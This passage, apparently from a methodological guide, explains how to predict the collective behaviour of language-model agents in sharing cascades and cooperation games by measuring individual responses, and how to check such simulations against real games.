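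The researchers point out that we should expect this accuracy, because the agents saw only the post and two numbers. The forecasts failed when the researchers left out the number of contacts, and this result is more informative. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. A response function based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post would give the same prediction in both cases.

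The errors were largest in networks where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest. In these networks, ignoring the number of contacts changed the predicted share of agents reached by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. This was partly because the simplified function gave every number of contacts equal weight, however few agents had it. But weighting each number by how common it was didn't remove the error.

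No single correction would have fixed the forecasts. Ignoring the number of contacts usually made them overstate how easily posts spread, but it made them miss a large cascade for a post about gun rights on the sparsest network. When one of their three contacts had shared this post, agents shared it 82% of the time, while the simplified function predicted 45%. The simplified function wasn't always worse, since it came closer to the real agents' behaviour on two of the three networks for a post about defunding the police.

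Each of the company's six agents has five partners, so a tester only needs to measure how an agent responds to five others. Using responses from a much larger group would be a mistake, because in Baumann and Starnini's calculations, responses measured with 155 contacts gave bad forecasts even for networks where every agent had the same, smaller number of contacts.

The study used one small model and one prompt, and the agents had no memory. Sharing a post was free and irreversible in this experiment, whereas contributing to a pot costs money and players can change their minds every round. The results show that the method can work, but not how accurately it would predict contributions.

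### Similar totals from different responses

A simulation can get a group's overall level of cooperation about right even when its agents don't respond to others as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing language models with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Hundreds of players each made one choice per round, which applied to all of their neighbours in a network. The researchers tried nine open-weight models on a grid where each agent had four neighbours, then used the one whose cooperation rate was closest to people's, a version of Llama 4.

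Cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On the grid it averaged 29%, compared with 37% for people. This is fairly close, though partly because the researchers had picked the best match out of nine.

Individual agents were much less like people. Their cooperation rates on the grid had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. The researchers also measured how likely an agent was to cooperate for each fraction of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. They did this separately for agents that had just cooperated and those that had just defected.

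After defecting, the agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. After cooperating, their probability of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced this difference only to 25 points.

Matching the total is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will still work after something changes. If the company's simulation correctly predicts how much of the budget six GPT-4o agents leave, it may be right because two errors cancel out. Replacing one agent with a different model could then make the forecast badly wrong. The tester should compare responses as well as totals, and the conditions compared should include the agent's own last move.

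### What the agents expect

Two agents that see the same moves may also respond differently because they expect different things. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) studied this in a public goods game with 12 agents in groups of four. After each of 20 rounds, every agent privately reported what it considered a typical contribution and a socially acceptable one.

These expectations helped predict what the agents did next. For each token by which an agent's idea of an acceptable contribution exceeded what it had just given, its next contribution rose by 0.21 tokens on average. For its idea of a typical contribution, the increase was 0.17 tokens. Some of this could be chance, since an unusually low contribution tends to be followed by a higher one anyway. Controlling for the current contribution made the effects smaller but didn't eliminate them. GPT-4o-mini was an exception,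 as its view of what was acceptable didn't reliably predict its next contribution. It also declined to give a view about a quarter of the time.

Asking about expectations also changed the agents' behaviour, raising contributions in all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10. The agents saw their earlier answers when they next chose a contribution, so the answers may have worked as mild instructions, as stated intentions seem to. Testers can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation and keeping the answer out of the game.

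### Choosing which conditions to measure

The tester can start by listing everything the agents will see that may change during the game, such as the others' last moves, the agent's own last move, the remaining budget and the round number. The tester can then change one at a time to see which affect the model's choice. Some may matter only in combination, so the tester should be cautious about dropping any that affect the payoffs.

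The test should also present other players' moves as the real game does. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B play a repeated public goods game. The group did best when agents saw only an anonymous summary of the last round, and worse when they could see every other agent's past actions. Answers collected with one display may therefore poorly predict how models play with the other.

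The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the company tests six levels of the others' average contribution, three levels of the agent's own last move and three levels of the remaining budget. That makes 54 conditions, and collecting 50 answers for each takes 2,700 queries per model. A ten-round game with six agents takes only 60 queries, so the company could run 45 real games with the same number of queries. If it has already decided which agents to use, it should run the games instead.

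Measuring how models respond to others becomes worthwhile when there are many possible groups. With three candidate models, the company would need 8,100 queries to measure them all, compared with 50,400 to run 30 games for each of the 28 possible groups. Having each model write its whole strategy as a program, as Willis and colleagues did, would take fewer queries, but a model may not follow its own program when it chooses move by move.

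Some conditions need more precise estimates than others. The standard error of a probability can be as high as 7 percentage points with 50 answers and 3.5 with 200. The conditions that come up most often in a few pilot games need more answers, as do those close to a tipping point, where a small error can change whether the budget is predicted to survive. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post because they covered agents with up to 155 contacts.

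The simulation should draw from the full set of answers instead of using their average. Suppose each player in the collective-risk game gives €0 or €4 with equal probability in each round. Six players will then miss the €120 target in about 45% of ten-round games, but a simulation that used the average of €2 would have them collect exactly €120 every time.

### Checking the simulation against real groups

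The next step is to run some real games and compare them with the simulation. Ten games are enough to reveal a large error. If the simulation predicts that 90% of groups will keep some budget and only five out of ten do, it is almost certainly wrong, because if the prediction were correct, five or fewer would do so in only about one in 600 sets of ten games. The company would learn very little from a result of eight out of ten, because even if the prediction were correct, eight or fewer would keep some budget about a quarter of the time.

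The tester can compare the measured responses with the 540 moves made after the first round in the same ten games. These moves aren't independent, but they can show where the simulation goes wrong before the final totals do.

The tester can also check whether memory matters by comparing agents that faced the same measured condition but arrived there by different routes. For example, the others' average contribution may have risen from 2 tokens to 6 in one game and fallen from 10 to 6 in another. If agents consistently act differently in the two cases, the conditions need to include more of the history. Including it is manageable when memory is short. Flint and colleagues, for example, predicted the effects of group size on conventions from agents' responses to their last few meetings. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such details one at a time until the simulated and real groups agree.

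To find out whether talk matters, the tester can run some games without messages. If the simulation predicts those games well but fails when the agents can talk, the messages are probably responsible. Talk had a clear effect in Muralidharan and colleagues' game, where agents that had given less than their group raised their contributions more if the groups could talk.

A tester can't list every message an agent might receive, but can estimate how agents respond by observing groups that are already talking. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics of Agents* with groups of usually 32 agents, which exchanged messages about maths problems or political statements for eight rounds. The researchers assumed that an agent's chance of choosing an answer depended on its own leaning and on the current answers of the agents it was connected to. They estimated the strength of each influence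 from the observed changes of opinion. The resulting rule predicted how opinions would change on new questions and in new kinds of network, even though it didn't use the wording of the messages.

An agent gives up nothing by stating an opinion, so the same rule might not work for contributions. The company could still use the approach. It would run games with messages switched on, estimate the agents' responses from some of the games, and check the forecasts against the rest.
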